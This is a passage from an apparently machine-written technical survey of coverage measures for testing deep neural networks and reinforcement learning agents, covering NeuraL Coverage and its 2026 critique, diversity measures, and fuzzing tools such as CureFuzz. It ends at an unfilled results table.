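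### The dispute over holding size constant

At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues presented *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), which seemed to contradict this. They measured how well the coverage of each project's suite predicted the share of mutants it killed, using about 250 Java projects. Statement coverage was the best predictor, ahead of block, branch and path coverage, and adding suite size to the model did not improve the prediction. They argued that their question was the more practical one, because developers seldom compare suites and usually evaluate the only one they have.

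Gopinath and Holmes later worked on the disagreement together in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that researchers should not hold suite size constant by drawing random suites, because developers do not aim for a fixed number of tests or pick tests at random from a pool. Coverage and size are also so closely related that holding one constant necessarily weakens the other's correlation with faults.

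They add a statistical objection to studies that ask whether each suite detects one particular fault. The answer is yes or no, and this limits how high an ordinary (Pearson) correlation can go. If a share p of the suites detects the fault and coverage follows a bell curve, the maximum is:

r<sub>max</sub> = e<sup>−z²/2</sup> / √(2πp(1 − p))

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum correlation is 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. Of the 6,068 tests available for the Closure Compiler, 23 detect one particular real fault. A suite with a random tenth of the tests has a probability of about 0.9<sup>23</sup>, or 9%, of missing all 23. So about 91% of such suites detect the fault, and even a perfect measure could not correlate with detection above 0.56, which is usually labeled a moderate correlation.

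This limit doesn't apply directly to the 2014 figures, because Inozemtseva and Holmes counted thousands of mutants per program and used a rank correlation. The objection about random suites does apply. The two 2014 results are compatible, because coverage can distinguish well-tested projects from badly tested ones and still be a poor guide to which of two equally large suites is better.

Asking whether coverage predicts faults among test suites of equal size is more realistic for neural networks than for code. Photographs are easy to collect, but someone has to label them before they can serve as tests, so a tester who can label only 300 has to choose which ones.

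### Three claims about coverage of networks

Papers on network coverage often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Of two test suites of the same size, the one with higher coverage finds more faults.
- Networks become more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes to the input, when developers test and retrain them with high-coverage suites.
- A search that aims for coverage finds more failures than a search that aims for something else.

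Any of these could be true without the others. For example, coverage could be a good way to choose photographs for labelling even if an attack could find thousands of failures without using it.

### Counting faults in a network

To test whether coverage predicts faults, researchers have to count faults, but a network has no faulty line of code. The easy substitute is to count mispredictions. Suppose one suite of 300 images produces 20 errors, all open-topped 4s that the network classifies as 9s, and another produces 8 errors of six different kinds. The first suite produces more mispredictions, but a developer would learn more from the second.

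In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues estimated faults by grouping similar errors. They collected all the training and test images that a network misclassified. Another network, VGG-16, converted each image into 512 numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. They added the correct class and the class the network chose, compressed these 514 numbers into fewer, and ran an algorithm that looks for dense groups. They counted each group as one fault and discarded images that belonged to no group. A digit-recognition network that misread 8,055 training images and 1,215 test images had 85 faults by this method.

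The number of faults that a suite finds is then the number of groups from which it contains at least one image.

The researchers used retraining to test whether errors in the same group shared a cause. For each of the ten largest groups in two photograph networks, they added 85% of the group's images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. The original network had got all of these images wrong. The retrained networks got 67% and 69% of them right on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. Errors in the same group therefore tend to share a cause. The improvement in other groups may mean that some causes overlap, as the researchers suggest, or that any retraining changes the network's answers on borderline images.

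Researchers still disagree about what to count, and the choice can decide a study's result. In 2026, Kim and colleagues raised a similar doubt about the ranking of test suites used as the correct answer in an evaluation of NeuraL Coverage.

### Seven measures in 210 configurations

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used six combinations of a network and a set of images: two for handwritten digits, two for small photographs, one for clothes and one for house numbers. For each combination they drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). They measured seven kinds of coverage, which gave 6 × 5 × 7 = 210 configurations. For each configuration they calculated the Spearman correlation between a suite's coverage and its number of faults, so they only compared suites of the same size. All the images were ordinary test data.

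| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage (k = 1,000) | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage (k = 3) | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 |

Only 18 of the 210 correlations were positive and statistically significant. If coverage were unrelated to faults, chance alone would produce about five. No measure predicted faults consistently across networks and suite sizes, so the surplus gives a tester little to rely on. In one digit-recognition network, the correlation for neuron boundary coverage was −0.30 with 100 images and +0.32 with 200, both significant.

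The study could have missed weak relationships. With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.15 would usually go unnoticed. The digit networks were also unusually inaccurate. Their accuracies were 84.5% and 87.9%, while Yang and colleagues' versions of the same designs exceeded 98%. Networks with fewer errors might behave differently. The 210 configurations also exclude the MC/DC variants. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried one of these, sign-sign coverage, but their results for one network differed from those originally published, and the software failed on the others.

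Even so, this study is the most direct evidence on the claim that coverage predicts faults, because it compares test suites of equal size, uses natural images and tries to count the causes of errors instead of the errors themselves.

### Diversity as an alternative to coverage

The same experiment tested a measure that does not look inside the network. Geometric diversity describes each image by its VGG-16 features and asks how far apart the images in a suite are. If V is a table with one row of features per image, then:

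G = det(V V<sup>T</sup>)

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For example, if two images with two features each have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), they share no features and G is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), G is 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.36. If the rows are identical, G is 0. Aghababaeyan and colleagues confirmed that the score of a 100-image suite rises as the suite includes more classes.

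Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with faults in all 30 configurations. A simpler measure, based on the standard deviation of each feature, had one in 10 of them. Neither score requires labels or running the network under test.

The correlations were consistent but weak. For the digit and clothes networks and one of the photograph networks, they were between 0.25 and 0.39, which Inozemtseva and Holmes would class as low. Choosing the more diverse of two suites would only slightly improve a tester's chance of picking the one that finds more faults.

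The result may also be circular, because VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity score and the fault groups. A suite that is spread out in those features might touch more groups for that reason alone. To check for this, the researchers grouped all the test images, whether the model got them right or wrong, and tested whether suites that touched more of these general groups also found more faults. They did not, and the eight correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17. This is reassuring, but the check covered only two of the six combinations and still used VGG-16 features.

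In preliminary experiments that the paper does not include, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the misprediction rate. This result is harder to explain, because the number of mispredictions and the number of faults should be close in small suites. For example, a digit network with a 12% error rate makes about 12 errors on 100 images, and those errors would fall into about 11 of the 85 groups if all the groups were equally common. The finding for diversity would be stronger if another team repeated it with a different way of counting faults.

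Diversity also lacks two properties that people want from coverage. It has no list of requirements, so a score never means that testing is complete. The score can also fall when a suite grows, because adding an almost identical image multiplies G by a number close to zero. It is useful for comparing suites of the same size, which is how the experiment used it.

### Adversarial failures and critical pathways

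Early papers on network coverage reported better results, and most of them used adversarial examples as failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which coverage correlated with the number of misclassified images when test suites contained adversarial examples, but not when all the images were natural.

Adversarial images can make coverage correlate with failures even when all the suites are the same size. If suites of 100 images contain 0, 20 or 40 adversarial ones, failures rise with the number of adversarial images, because those images are failures by definition. Coverage tends to rise too, because altering the images pushes some neurons to unusual outputs. The two will correlate even if coverage cannot distinguish between any two suites of ordinary photographs.

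Li and colleagues gave a related explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Fine-grained criteria divide a network's behaviour into a huge number of small regions. In a preliminary exploration, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space, while the available natural images were very sparse. A search for adversarial examples can therefore succeed almost anywhere, including in regions that the tests have already covered. They argue that the adversarial search explains the failures reported in earlier work better than the accompanying rise in coverage does.

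A more recent positive result concerns pathways of neurons. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a debugging method that compares the parts of a program active in failing tests with those active in passing ones. One of the formulas they used, Tarantula, works like this for a single part:

suspicion = (share of failing tests that use it) / (share of failing tests that use it + share of passing tests that use it)

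If 90% of failing tests and 20% of passing tests use a part, its suspiciousness score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. Hashemifar and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the neurons that mattered to each answer, then linked the most suspicious ones from layer to layer into critical pathways. They report that coverage of these pathways correlated positively with the number of failed tests.

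This is a promising way to look for failures, but it is weaker evidence that coverage measures how thorough a suite is. The method selects pathways that are connected with failing tests, so tests that activate them are likely to fail more often. The correlation is also with failed tests rather than distinct faults, and many of the failures may share a cause. As with ordinary programs, such a correlation supports a coverage measure only when the suites compared are the same size.

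### Robustness and retraining

The largest study of coverage and robustness compares networks instead of test suites. For *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks on digits and small photographs. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on each method's adversarial examples, for a total of 100 networks.

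The two main measures of robustness were the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. With a constant of 3, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest input change an attacker needs to change the network's answer, so a higher score means a more robust network.

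For each type of image, Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through all the networks and used Kendall's τ to measure the correlation between coverage and robustness. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak and limited to photographs.

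These figures do not show whether a test suite with higher coverage finds more faults, because every network faced the same tests and the differences in coverage came from the networks. The equivalent for ordinary software would be to run one suite on 100 programs and check whether the programs with higher coverage contain fewer bugs, which there is no strong reason to expect.

The retraining results are more relevant. Dong and colleagues compared the coverage gained by adding adversarial examples to the tests with the robustness gained by retraining on such examples. They found no positive correlation for any measure, and a negative one between top-k neuron coverage and the CLEVER score for photographs. The attacks succeeded on 25% to 94% of images, so the additions varied in size. Larger additions should make a positive correlation easier to find, so its absence is more informative.

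Yang and colleagues tested the same idea more directly in their replication of Yan and colleagues' work. They used DeepHunter, a tool that alters images by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and kept altered images that the network got wrong. They retrained some networks on images that raised coverage and others on images that did not. If coverage matters for retraining, the first group should improve more. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures, including the misclassification rate and how visible the alterations were (p-values between 0.079 and 0.487).

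The replication also retrained networks on sets of images with steadily increasing coverage, as Yan and colleagues had done, and again found that quality did not rise steadily with coverage. The retrained networks were also significantly less accurate on ordinary images than the original networks.

### Searches guided by coverage

Yang and colleagues compared DeepHunter's search with PGD and the fast gradient sign method, a gradient attack that needs less computation than PGD because it takes a single step. The networks misclassified significantly more of the two attacks' images than of DeepHunter's (p < 0.001).

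The comparison counts failures on altered images, so it does not show how many distinct faults either method found. Retraining on images from either DeepHunter or the gradient attacks did not repair the failures that the other method found.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of coverage. A gradient attack computes which way to change each pixel to increase the error, while DeepHunter tries random alterations and uses coverage to choose among the results. DeepHunter might perform worse because coverage is a poor guide or because random alterations are inefficient. A comparison with the same random alterations and no coverage guidance would separate these explanations. Harel-Canada and colleagues came closer to such a test by adding a coverage term to existing attacks, and the success rate fell.

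Results from Hashemifar and colleagues suggest that the search method can greatly affect fault detection. Their best version activated the neurons on a suspicious pathway one after another and reached a fault detection rate of 96.75%. Another version also targeted pathways but used ordinary gradient ascent, and it reached 60.61%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, an older tool that targets individual neurons.

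## NeuraL Coverage and the 2026 critique of it

Many of the measures that performed poorly in these studies treat each neuron separately and depend on settings the tester must choose, such as a threshold or a number of sections. Yuan and colleagues proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC) at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023 to fix both problems. NLC has no settings and measures how widely the outputs of each layer vary over a test suite.

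Kim and colleagues presented their critique of NLC at the same conference in 2026. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped devise surprise coverage, one of the measures that Yuan and colleagues had found inadequate.

### Eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues began with eight requirements for a coverage measure:

1. It should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely, not just record whether the output passed a threshold.
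2. It should preferably reflect correlations between neurons.
3. It should analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It should consider density, meaning which outputs are common and which are rare.
5. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
6. It should work as a matrix calculation, which graphics processors can do quickly.
7. It should be quick to update when new tests arrive.
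8. It should preferably have no settings.

In their analysis, only NLC met all eight requirements. But the list does not require that coverage never fall when a tester adds tests, or that it have a maximum.

### The formula

NLC starts from the variance of each neuron's output o, which is its average squared distance from the mean. E stands for the average over all tests:

σ<sup>2</sup> = E[(o − E[o])<sup>2</sup>]

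The covariance of two neurons a and b shows whether their outputs vary together:

cov(a, b) = E[(a − E[a])(b − E[b])]

It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance matrix of a layer lists this value for every pair of neurons, with the variances on the diagonal. NLC averages the absolute values in the matrix and adds up the results for all layers. For a layer with m neurons:

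NLC<sub>layer</sub> = (1 / m<sup>2</sup>) × Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |cov(i, j)|

In the braking network, the three hidden neurons output (2, 0, 0) for the test at 1 metre and (0, 6, 1) for the test at 9 metres. Their variances are 1, 9 and 0.25, and their covariances are −3, −0.5 and 1.5, each of which appears twice in the covariance matrix. The absolute values add up to 20.25, and dividing by the matrix's 9 entries gives 2.25. The score forms a second layer with one neuron, whose outputs of 2 and −2 have a variance of 4. Adding the values for the two layers gives an NLC of 6.25.

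### What Yuan and colleagues reported

Yuan and colleagues found that NLC correlated significantly with the diversity of test suites, for both images and text. They had no independent ranking of the suites by quality, so they built suites whose ranking they considered obvious.

For diversity, they compared a test set of 10,000 real images with two suites made by adding random noise to copies of only 100 of those images. One suite had 10,000 images and the other had 100,000. They argued that a good measure should rank the real images first and the smaller noisy suite last.

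To test whether the measures respond to faults, Yuan and colleagues compared suites of adversarial examples with the ordinary test set. They expected the adversarial suites to score higher, and on many existing measures the suites did. For a harder comparison, they altered 1,000 test images with the same attacks but kept only alterations that left the network's answer unchanged. This suite was a tenth the size of the test set and caused no new errors, so they expected it to score lower than the test set, but it did so only on NLC. They concluded that the other measures were reacting to the alterations and not to failures.

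They also used NLC to guide a search that repeatedly alters inputs, and reported that the search exposed higher-quality and more varied errors.

### More tests, lower coverage

NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. In an example by Kim and colleagues, two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one and may be better, since the new outputs could come from inputs near a decision boundary.

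The same thing happens in the braking network. Adding a test at 5 metres, which produces a new activation pattern, lowers NLC from 6.25 to 5.06. Adding one at 9.8 metres instead, where the network wrongly brakes, lowers it to 5.12.

Yuan and colleagues had partly foreseen this problem and proposed updating NLC only when a new input raises it. The score then never falls, but it depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and +5 and −5 are discarded because they would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. Running the tests one at a time in the order +10, +5, −10, −5 gives about 72.2.

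Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two image collections. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest NLC as a share of the highest.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These are the largest gaps among 20 orders, so two random orders would usually differ by less. A tester can get the same score every time by keeping the order fixed, but a difference of a few percent between two suites may then reflect only how someone sorted the files. Removing the rule about increases makes the score independent of order, but the score can then fall again.

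### What the total hides

The last layer contributed over 89% of NLC in every case that Kim and colleagues examined. Layers differ in output size, and variance magnifies the difference because outputs ten times as large have a hundred times the variance. How thoroughly a test suite exercises the earlier layers therefore has little effect on the total.

One could defend this result by arguing that deeper layers represent more meaningful features, and researchers who must pick a single layer often pick the deepest. Kim and colleagues reply that Yuan and colleagues set out to include every layer. Kim's group suggests reporting coverage for each layer separately, as coverage tools for ordinary software do for files and functions. The drawback is that one test suite may score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, leaving no overall winner.

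Adding up absolute values also loses information about how neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices for three neurons, in which every neuron has a variance of 4. In the first matrix, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values in each matrix add up to 16, so both give the same NLC.

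They propose using the determinant instead, which is 56 for one matrix and 48 for the other. It measures the volume over which the outputs spread, much as geometric diversity does for image features. They acknowledge that it takes more computation and would leave NLC's basic problems in place. Another practical weakness is that it is zero if any neuron in the layer gives the same output on every test, however much the others vary.

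### The disputed rankings

Kim and colleagues also question the rankings that Yuan and colleagues treated as correct. A suite with low coverage can still find faults, as in the van program, and a suite of only adversarial examples may leave most ordinary behaviour untested. There is therefore no reason to insist that the adversarial suite's coverage be higher.

To test the ranking by diversity, they compared how often neurons produced each level of output on the full CIFAR-10 test set and on noisy suites made from 100 images. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.00008 when the 100 images came from 100 different clusters and 0.0114, over a hundred times higher, when they all came from one cluster. A noisy suite can therefore produce neuron outputs distributed much like those of the full test set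 if the tester chooses the original images from many clusters.

This is weaker evidence about diversity than it appears, because the comparison uses averaged distributions. A small sample can match the average of a large population without containing its rare members. The result shows that the ranking depends on the definition of diversity, but most people would call 10,000 different photographs more diverse than 100 photographs with noise.

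To rank the test suites by faults, Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime, which imitates common developer mistakes, to generate 101 mutants for CIFAR-10. The ordinary test set killed 44, and a suite of altered images whose predictions had not changed killed 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such a suite was the weaker one. Kim and colleagues argue that the alterations push images closer to the network's decision boundaries, where a mutant is more likely to give a different answer.

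A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered suite is better. Even if both suites killed the same 44 mutants and the altered suite killed two more, chance alone would put both extra mutants on the same side half the time. Still, the near-tie casts doubt on the assumption that the altered suite must be worse. It would be stronger evidence if the altered suite were much smaller than the test set, as it was in the 2023 study, but Kim and colleagues do not give its size. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

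They recommend comparing coverage measures on a series of test suites in which each contains the one before, so that nobody can dispute the order. They would then check how each measure responds to suites that reveal more real or artificial faults. But the suites in such a series also grow, which brings back the effect of size that Inozemtseva and Holmes had tried to remove.

### Sections or continuous values

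NLC's problems come largely from two of its requirements. It must describe continuous outputs without dividing them up, and it must have no settings. As a result, it has no list of items to check off. Earlier measures had one because they divided the outputs into sections, but someone had to choose the sections.

The four outputs in the example by Kim and colleagues illustrate the drawback of each choice. Suppose the neuron's range runs from −10 to +10 and the tester divides it into equal sections.

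| Measure | +10 and −10 | All four outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two sections | 100% | 100% |
| Five sections | 40% | 80% |
| Twenty sections | 10% | 20% |
| Variance | 100 | 62.5 |

When coverage is measured by sections, adding tests never lowers it, but the same four tests can score anything from 20% to 100%, depending on the number of sections. Variance doesn't require choosing a number of sections, but it has no maximum, so a tester can't judge from a score of 62.5 how much remains to be done. Surprise values also have no maximum, so surprise coverage needs an upper bound and buckets.

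Neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage partly avoid the dilemma. They are the only measures in Guo and colleagues' overview of measures for feedforward networks that give a percentage and need no settings. But they count only neuron outputs outside the range seen in training. If the braking network's training data covered every distance from 0 to 10 metres, no test at those distances could push a neuron outside its training range, so both measures would stay at 0% even for a suite that included the failure at 9.8 metres.

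Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure could avoid the faults of NLC if it were based on volume. For a single neuron, this could be the distance between its lowest and highest outputs. Outputs of +10 and −10 give a distance of 20, and adding outputs of +5 and −5 does not change it, regardless of order. The measure would still have no natural expression as a percentage, and volumes are hard to calculate for layers with many neurons.

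A tester can count the branches in a written plan without choosing a threshold or a number of sections, though the count depends on how the author laid out the plan.

### NLC as a guide for generating tests

In their critique, Kim and colleagues agree that NLC can help tools generate tests, apart from the problem of falling scores, and they call the study of guided searches properly designed. A search only has to compare inputs to pick the most promising, so it does not require a maximum score. They also think NLC may be more useful to researchers comparing test sets than to developers deciding when to stop testing.

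Yuan and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2023, arguing that coverage of networks is not directly comparable to coverage of ordinary software and that developers should try to raise NLC as far as possible. They do not appear to have published a reply to the critique.

Later evidence suggests that the choice of coverage measure to guide a search may matter less than other parts of the search. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, cite the critique as a reason to study alternatives to NLC. They compared seven other coverage measures in searches that altered images with effects such as fog and blur. They tested each measure on four image collections, with three methods of choosing which image to alter next.

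One of the seven, latent space class dispersion, has the same weakness as NLC when used to score a whole suite. It is the average distance, in the network's internal representation, between the test images of each class and the centre of that class's training images, so adding a typical image lowers the score. This is not a problem during the search, because the tool compares each altered image only with the image it came from.

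Vekariya and colleagues then retrained the networks on the misclassified images that the searches had found. Accuracy on other such images rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, with only modest differences between the coverage measures. How the search chose images mattered much more. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the gain was about 84 points when the search spread its effort across the available images, but only about 24 points when it kept returning to recently altered ones.

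A search took about two hours on average with latent space class dispersion and more than two days with k-multisection neuron coverage. Every search Vekariya and colleagues ran used a coverage measure, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement came from using one.

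## Coverage for reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent acts many times in a row, and each action affects the situation it faces next, whereas an image classifier's answer for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. At every step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number calculated by a formula that the designer chose. Training adjusts the agent's policy by trial and error to make the total reward as high as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy relies on a neural network.

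A test of a reinforcement learning agent is a whole episode, which is the sequence of states and actions from a starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The tester chooses the starting state, but the agent's actions help determine every later state.

### Failures that build up over an episode

Suppose a delivery robot has enough charge for 1,000 metres and the depot is 800 metres away. At each of five crossings, it takes a quieter street that adds 50 metres. With only one detour, it would reach the depot with enough charge for another 150 metres. The five detours together make the route 1,050 metres long, so the robot stops 50 metres short of the depot.

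An oracle that checked each turn only against the traffic would pass all five. An oracle that also had access to the remaining charge could find the fatal mistake at the fifth crossing, where the robot had exactly enough charge left to go straight home. But it would have to compute what the robot could still have achieved from there, which is harder than comparing a predicted digit with its label.

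Randomness makes testing harder still. If pedestrians move at random, the same starting state can lead to different episodes. A policy that fails in 1% of runs from some starting state has only a 9.6% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach* (2022) says exhaustive testing of reinforcement learning agents is impossible because their state spaces are huge, their algorithms are opaque and running tests takes a lot of resources. It also criticises adversarial attacks that alter an agent's states or actions, because they often produce unrealistic situations. Its tool, STARLA, searches for failing episodes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates.

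### Neuron coverage on Mountain Car

Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, measured neuron coverage on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise. A car starts at the bottom of a valley with an engine too weak to climb the right-hand slope, so it has to roll back and forth to gain speed. The state is the car's position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. At each of at most 200 steps, the agent accelerates left, accelerates right or does neither. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the top and −1 for every other step.

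The researchers tested two deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward from each possible action so that the agent can choose the one with the highest estimate. Model A had four hidden layers and Model B had two. They trained each model five times for 1,000 episodes, and ran 20 test episodes for every training episode that reached the top.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative neuron coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
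| Test episodes | 37,260 | 74,240 |
| Test episodes that reached the top | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation between coverage and reward (Pearson) | −0.06 | −0.56 |

Model A had higher coverage in training than the other network but succeeded less often in tests. The comparison involves only these two networks, which have different designs. Training also changes a network's weights, so the training figure counts neurons that activated in any of thousands of slightly different versions of the network.

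The correlations compare episodes of the same model. In Model B, episodes with higher coverage tended to earn less reward, while in Model A the two were almost unrelated. Trujillo and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since an agent that tries many actions activates more neurons, but many of those actions do not help it reach the top. However, the agents explored at random only briefly. The probability of a random action started at 1 and fell by 0.05 after each episode, so it would have reached its minimum of 0.01 after about 20 of the 1,000 episodes.

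Episode length may also have contributed. A failed episode lasts all 200 steps, while a successful one can end sooner. If coverage was cumulative over each episode, failed episodes gave more neurons a chance to activate.

### Low reward and failure

*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) takes the negative correlation between neuron coverage and reward as confirmation that neuron coverage cannot properly assess the design or structure of these networks. But the correlation could be useful to testers, because if high-coverage episodes tend to go badly, choosing tests for their coverage would reveal more of the bad episodes. Trujillo and colleagues did not examine this possibility. They compared coverage with reward and did not count the failures that different test suites found.

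Reward is also a poor substitute for a count of failures. A car that reaches the top on step 110 earns −99, one that reaches it on step 190 earns −179, and one that never does earns −200. If the requirement is to reach the top within 200 steps, the second car passes, even though its reward is much closer to the third car's than to the first's. The reward formula may also leave out something important, such as damage to the car. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only catastrophic events such as collisions and falls as failures, however low the reward.

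In a later experiment that did count failures, Tappler and Lorber (2024, *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*) tested an agent that plays Super Mario Bros. They used a learned model of the game to select test cases in several ways. Intelligent selection found more failures but did not necessarily produce high neuron coverage.

Some neuron measures account for time. Guo and colleagues describe FalsifAI, a tool for testing neural controllers. It counts the neurons that activate at least once within a time window and, separately, those that stay active for a given duration. These measures describe the network's internals, so they do not directly show which situations the agent has faced.

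### Dividing the state space into cells

Researchers have also proposed counting states and actions. This makes most sense when the state includes everything relevant to what happens next, so that how the agent reached it makes no difference. This assumption, called the Markov property, fails if the state leaves out something relevant, such as the delivery robot's remaining charge.

Shi, Yin and Zheng proposed six measures of this kind in 2024, which Guo and colleagues summarise. They start from the range of states and actions that the agent explored in training. One of them, k-multisection state coverage, divides the range of each state variable into k equal sections. With n variables, this gives:

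state coverage = cells visited / k<sup>n</sup>

Another measure is whether the tests reach the boundaries of the state space, and two more apply the same ideas to actions. State-action coverage is the share of all possible state-action pairs that occur in the tests.

Dividing each of Mountain Car's two state variables into ten sections gives 100 cells, each 0.18 wide in position and 0.014 in velocity. With three actions, there are 300 state-action pairs. But a trained policy normally takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. If the action is constant within every cell, only 100 of the 300 pairs can occur, so state-action coverage cannot exceed 33%. The maximum is higher if the policy's action varies within some cells.

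The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. The last column assumes that tests could visit a million new cells per second.

| State variables | Cells with ten sections each | Time to visit every cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Mountain Car) | 100 | Less than a second |
| 6 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 1 second |
| 12 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 12 days |
| 20 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.2 million years |
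| 24 (BipedalWalker, a walking robot) | 10<sup>24</sup> | 32 billion years |

Optimized state coverage, the last of the six measures, can reduce this number by combining only a few variables at a time. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, and each pair has 100 cells, for a total of 19,000 cells, which tests could plausibly visit. However, a suite that covers every pair can still miss a failure that occurs only when three variables have particular values at once.

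### Unreachable cells and projections

Some cells are impossible to reach. In Mountain Car's leftmost section, for example, the car cannot be moving right at nearly full speed, because it has had no room to accelerate.

The cells the agent can reach also depend on its policy. Random actions might take the car to states that a trained agent would never enter. A tester can start the simulator in such a state, but a failure that follows may never occur in use. The highest coverage that realistic tests could achieve is therefore usually unknown.

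Full coverage would still leave gaps because, as in the braking network, the policy may choose different actions within one cell.

*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a measure called approximate pseudo-coverage, which projects the states onto a two-dimensional grid and measures how much of the grid they occupy. This keeps the number of cells small but merges many different states. If 20 variables were divided into ten sections each, a 10-by-10 grid would merge an average of 10<sup>18</sup> original cells into every grid cell. The measure also has no exact upper limit.

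The 2020 paper applies pseudo-coverage to training episodes instead of tests, using a pole-balancing task and a driving task. It warns that random simulation may leave gaps in the agent's experience, with possibly fatal results in the real world. High pseudo-coverage would show that the agent had practised in varied states, but not that it had learned to act correctly in them.

### Searching for unfamiliar episodes

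A tester with a limited budget can look for unfamiliar episodes without calculating a coverage percentage. One way is fuzz testing, which creates new tests by randomly changing existing ones. MDPFuzz, a fuzz tester by Pang and colleagues, uses the density of previously tested state sequences to estimate how unusual a sequence is. According to He and colleagues, it mainly alters tests that seem likely to lead to a crash. Their own tool, CureFuzz, gives more weight to novelty.

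CureFuzz measures novelty with two small neural networks that are separate from the agent. The target network T has random weights that never change. The predictor network P learns to imitate the target's output for every state that the tests visit. The novelty of a state s is the prediction error:

novelty(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖<sup>2</sup>

Suppose the target outputs (0.8, 0.2) for an unfamiliar state and the predictor outputs (0.1, 0.4). The error is 0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.53. After training on similar states, the predictor might output (0.75, 0.25), which reduces the error to 0.005. An episode's novelty is the average error over its states.

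CureFuzz then gives each stored test an "energy":

energy = e<sup>−α × reward</sup> + e<sup>β × novelty</sup> + γ × sensitivity

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term. Sensitivity is the distance between the final states of two episodes whose starting states differ very slightly. A test therefore has high energy if the agent did badly, if the episode was unfamiliar, or if a tiny change to the starting state led to a very different final state. The probability of choosing a test for alteration is proportional to its energy.

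If the altered test causes a crash, CureFuzz records the test. Otherwise, if the novelty exceeds a threshold or the reward is lower than before, it keeps the test to alter again. An episode's novelty depends on the earlier tests and has no natural maximum. These properties were a problem for NLC as a coverage measure, but they do not prevent CureFuzz from using novelty to choose its next test.

### Crashes found in twelve hours

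He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, a tool by Li and colleagues that uses a generative model to produce varied scenarios. They tested two driving agents in the CARLA simulator, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitating an expert. They also tested ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system made up of 45 networks, three agents that must reach landmarks without colliding (Coop Navi), and the BipedalWalker robot. All of these systems act over many steps, but only some were trained by reinforcement learning.

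Each search lasted 12 hours. The table gives the average number of crashes across repeated runs, and the last column covers a version of CureFuzz without the novelty measure.

| System | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
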